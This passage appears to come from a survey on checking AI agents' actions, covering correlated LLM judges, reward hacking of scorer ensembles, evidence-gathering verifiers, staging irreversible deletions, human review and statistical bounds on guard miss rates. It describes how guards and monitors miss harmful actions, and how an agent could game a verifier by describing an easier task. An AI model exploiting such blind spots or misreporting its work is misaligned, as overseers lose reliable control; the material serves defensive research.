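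Correlations between language models are high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the best model beat the majority vote by 84.2% to 77.7%.

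Agreement between scorers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items but wrong on about 9% of those. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every scorer overrates the deletion of "archive" by 0.5, their outputs are the same as if the deletion really were 0.5 better. Penalising disagreement can't help with such an error, because the error causes none. Their experiment used five scorers and 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics. The ensemble picked a right answer about three percentage points more often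 than a single scorer did on average. No other way of combining the scores, including a penalty for uncertainty, clearly beat the plain mean. However, the model that wrote the answers succeeded on only 3% of attempts, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between methods.

Scorers can also each check something different. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, used scorers that differed in the model, the aspect they checked and how they checked it, and selected the answer with the most approvals. With 16 answers per problem from Gemini 1.5 Flash, this got 66.0% of competition problems right, compared with 61.7% for a trained reward model and 59.0% for choosing the most common answer. With GPT-4o's answers, the reward model did better, with 80.7% compared with 76.3%. The scorers were also of a different kind from the reward model, so the comparison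 doesn't isolate the benefit of having several.

A developer might let an agent act only when every guard approves. Suppose 2% of harmful actions fool every guard, and each guard independently misses about 8% of the rest. One guard then approves about 10% of harmful actions, three approve 2.05%, and ten approve 2.0%. If each guard also wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable actions, independently of the others, three guards let 73% of acceptable actions through and ten let only 35% through. After the first few guards, each new one blocks more acceptable actions but stops almost no additional harmful ones.

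An average correlation can understate how useful a different kind of evidence is. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that a signal from outside the language models may help in the few cases where one vote decides the result. On the shared drive, for example, a list of the files in "archive" could be more useful than ten more opinions about the command.

### Letting the checker look

Much of the information a scorer needs is often on the computer but missing from the agent's record. *VeriCUA* (2026) distinguishes the recorded attempt, the current screen, and stored files, databases and settings, which can hold changes that the screen doesn't show. A checker that can read all three relies less on guesswork.

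Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built such a checker for agents that operate computers. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and looks at earlier screenshots if these aren't enough. If it is still uncertain, it runs commands or uses the computer itself. On 361 desktop tasks, it judged 92.9% of finished attempts correctly, according to human reviewers. The same model judged 84.7% correctly when it only read the actions and recent screenshots. Of the attempts the checker approved, 6% had failed, compared with 12% of those the model approved from reading alone.

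Most of these checks only read information. When Cui and colleagues barred the checker from changes such as writing files or altering settings, it could examine the same environment several times without a reset, and a majority vote among its verdicts was more accurate than a single verdict. But the checker is slow, needing an average of 17 steps per attempt, compared with the 28 the agent had needed to do the task.

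*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence for each approval. One model lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't lower the standard by describing an easier task. Other models plan, run and review a check for each requirement, and an ordinary program computes the verdict. A check that crashes or can't be run never counts in the agent's favour.

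Sun and colleagues compared this system with a method that scores only the record, using the same model for both. On 36 terminal tasks with five attempts each, some successful and some not, the evidence-based system chose a successful attempt 30 times and the scoring method did so 24 times. In two of its six failures, the evidence-based system approved a bad attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only good attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

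The system can also check an agent's claims while the agent works. With these checks, the agent completed 73 of 87 terminal tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. Some checks run programs, which is safe in a disposable copy but not always on a live machine.

Both systems mostly judge completed work, so their accuracy doesn't carry over directly to proposed actions. But a checker could gather some of the same evidence before an agent acts. Before the agent deletes "archive", the checker could list the files, find the contracts and search for a backup. It would still have to identify the contracts as important, and the files could change between the check and the deletion. Reading also can't show what an unfamiliar payment button will do, and some reads that seem harmless have effects. For example, opening a single-use link uses it up.

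### Keeping irreversible actions out of the search

The remedies so far make wrong scores rarer. A developer can also make them less harmful by letting the agent search freely only over actions it can undo. On the shared drive, the agent could list folders and compare dates without asking, but it would need separate approval to delete anything.

WebOperator, the tree search by Dihan and colleagues, partly does this. When it shortens its list of actions to try, it keeps at most one possibly destructive action, the one with the highest score. In tests on 155 simulated tasks, the success rate stayed at 51.6% when they added this handling of destructive actions, together with checkpoints for going back. But the search can still carry out the destructive action it keeps, and Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the accuracy of its PRM.

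Staging lets the agent prepare an irreversible action without completing it, for example by saving an email as a draft, filling a shopping basket without paying, or moving files to a holding folder. A checker or a person then reviews the prepared result. This also helps catch harm from a series of steps that each look harmless, because the reviewer sees their combined effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much to check at once. Checking a whole plan in advance can stop harm before it starts, but requires a complete plan. When plans change, a checker can review one action at a time instead, though it can't examine actions the agent hasn't proposed yet.

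Staging an action can delay its benefit. If the agent moves "archive" to a holding folder for 30 days, the team can get its contracts back, but the drive stays full for another 30 days.

Fixed rules can enforce part of this without a learned scorer. *Look Before You Leap: Pre-Action Verification for LLM Agents* (2026), which is separate from the paper by Wanyan and colleagues, proposes a program that refuses any action it can't confirm to be valid and unambiguous. If it wrongly refuses an action, the agent can try again, so the mistake only causes a delay. But the program doesn't check whether the intended change is a good idea, so it would allow a correctly written command to delete "archive".

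A person can review some actions before they are taken. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) has a model answer yes or no before every action that changes something, and blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold set on calibration data. A blocked action can go to another agent, back for replanning, or to a person. The person reviews fewer actions this way, but never sees a harmful action that the model confidently approves. Asking the person about every irreversible action avoids this problem, but requires a rule for recognising such actions.

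Human review takes a lot of time at scale. Suppose a company's agents carry out 20,000 actions a day and a rule sends 5% of them to a person. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 requests take more than eight hours. If only 37% of the flagged actions change data, as in WebOperator's tests, reviewers spend over five of those hours on harmless ones. The agents also have to wait for approval, perhaps overnight. And a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

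Better requests would reduce these problems. People are likely to approve "Delete archive?" quickly, but they have a reason to stop if the request also shows that the archive holds 40 signed contracts and has no backup. The checker can collect that information using read-only actions. Combining similar actions into one request also saves time, as long as the list stays short enough to read.

### What a test can certify

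Before relying on a guard, a developer will want to know how often it misses harmful actions. Suppose it catches all $n$ harmful actions in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, a perfect result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

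Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful cases with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss. OSGuard contains 128 unsafe actions, so even a perfect score on it would only show that the miss rate is below about 2.3%.

The cases also have to be independent. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each, a guard that handles one variation will probably handle the others. In the extreme case, the 3,000 tests count as only 30, and the bound is 10% instead of 0.1%.

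Collecting natural cases is hard because harmful proposals are rare. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, someone would have to review about six million actions to find 3,000 harmful ones. Testing the whole agent can take less work. If it completes 3,000 independent tasks in a realistic sandbox without doing harm, the rate of harmful tasks is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This test requires a reliable way to detect harm. Even a 0.1% rate would mean an average of one harmful task a day for an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day.

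Testing the whole agent also measures the effect of selecting among candidates, as long as the agent draws as many in the test as it will in use.

Certifying the size of scoring errors can require even more data. Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on how far the winning answer's score can exceed its true quality, and applied it to school mathematics using 80 pairs of answers. The bound was valid but too loose to be useful in any of 855 settings. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

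All these bounds apply only to situations like those in the test. Suppose a guard's true miss rate is 0.1% for harmful actions proposed with the tested tools. The company then adds a tool that accounts for 2% of harmful proposals, and the guard misses half of those. Its overall miss rate is now about 1.1%, eleven times the original rate. A new policy, a software update or a different mix of users can have the same effect, so developers need to repeat the test after such changes and keep checking samples from real use.

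### Better scorers or less dependence on them

The case for investing in scorers is that good ones help agents a lot. In the terminal experiments by Kang and colleagues, replacing a weak scorer with a strong one raised the success rate by 17 points with the same policy. A better scorer also helps on every turn, not just those where a restriction applies. Restrictions require judgement too, because something has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a person can't review everything a large number of agents do. On this view, strict limits mainly make up for a weakness that better models won't have.

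The argument against relying on a reward model's average accuracy is that it hides the rare, severe errors that search and training can both exploit. A test large enough to rule out such errors is often impractical, and it goes out of date when the tools change. A limit on permissions holds however wrong the score is, so an agent without permission to delete "archive" can't delete it even if the model scores the deletion at 0.99.

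Much of the disagreement depends on whether irreversible actions are few and easy to recognise. When they are, as with payments and permanent deletions, limits hardly restrict the agent's work and protect against unforeseen errors. But in tasks such as negotiating by email, almost every action changes something outside the agent's control. Strict limits would leave the agent with little to do, so its safety depends much more on the scorer.

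The two approaches can also reinforce each other. Suppose a guard approves 10% of harmful irreversible actions. Halving its error rate brings this to 5%. The developer could instead keep the guard as it is and have a person review every action that a rule marks as irreversible. If the rule misses 5% of irreversible actions and the person wrongly approves 10% of the harmful ones they review, 14.5% of the guard's false approvals get through, or about 1.5% of all harmful irreversible actions. This holds only if the person's mistakes are independent of the guard's. If both read the same misleading description of an action, the person may approve most of what the guard approved, in which case the review adds little.
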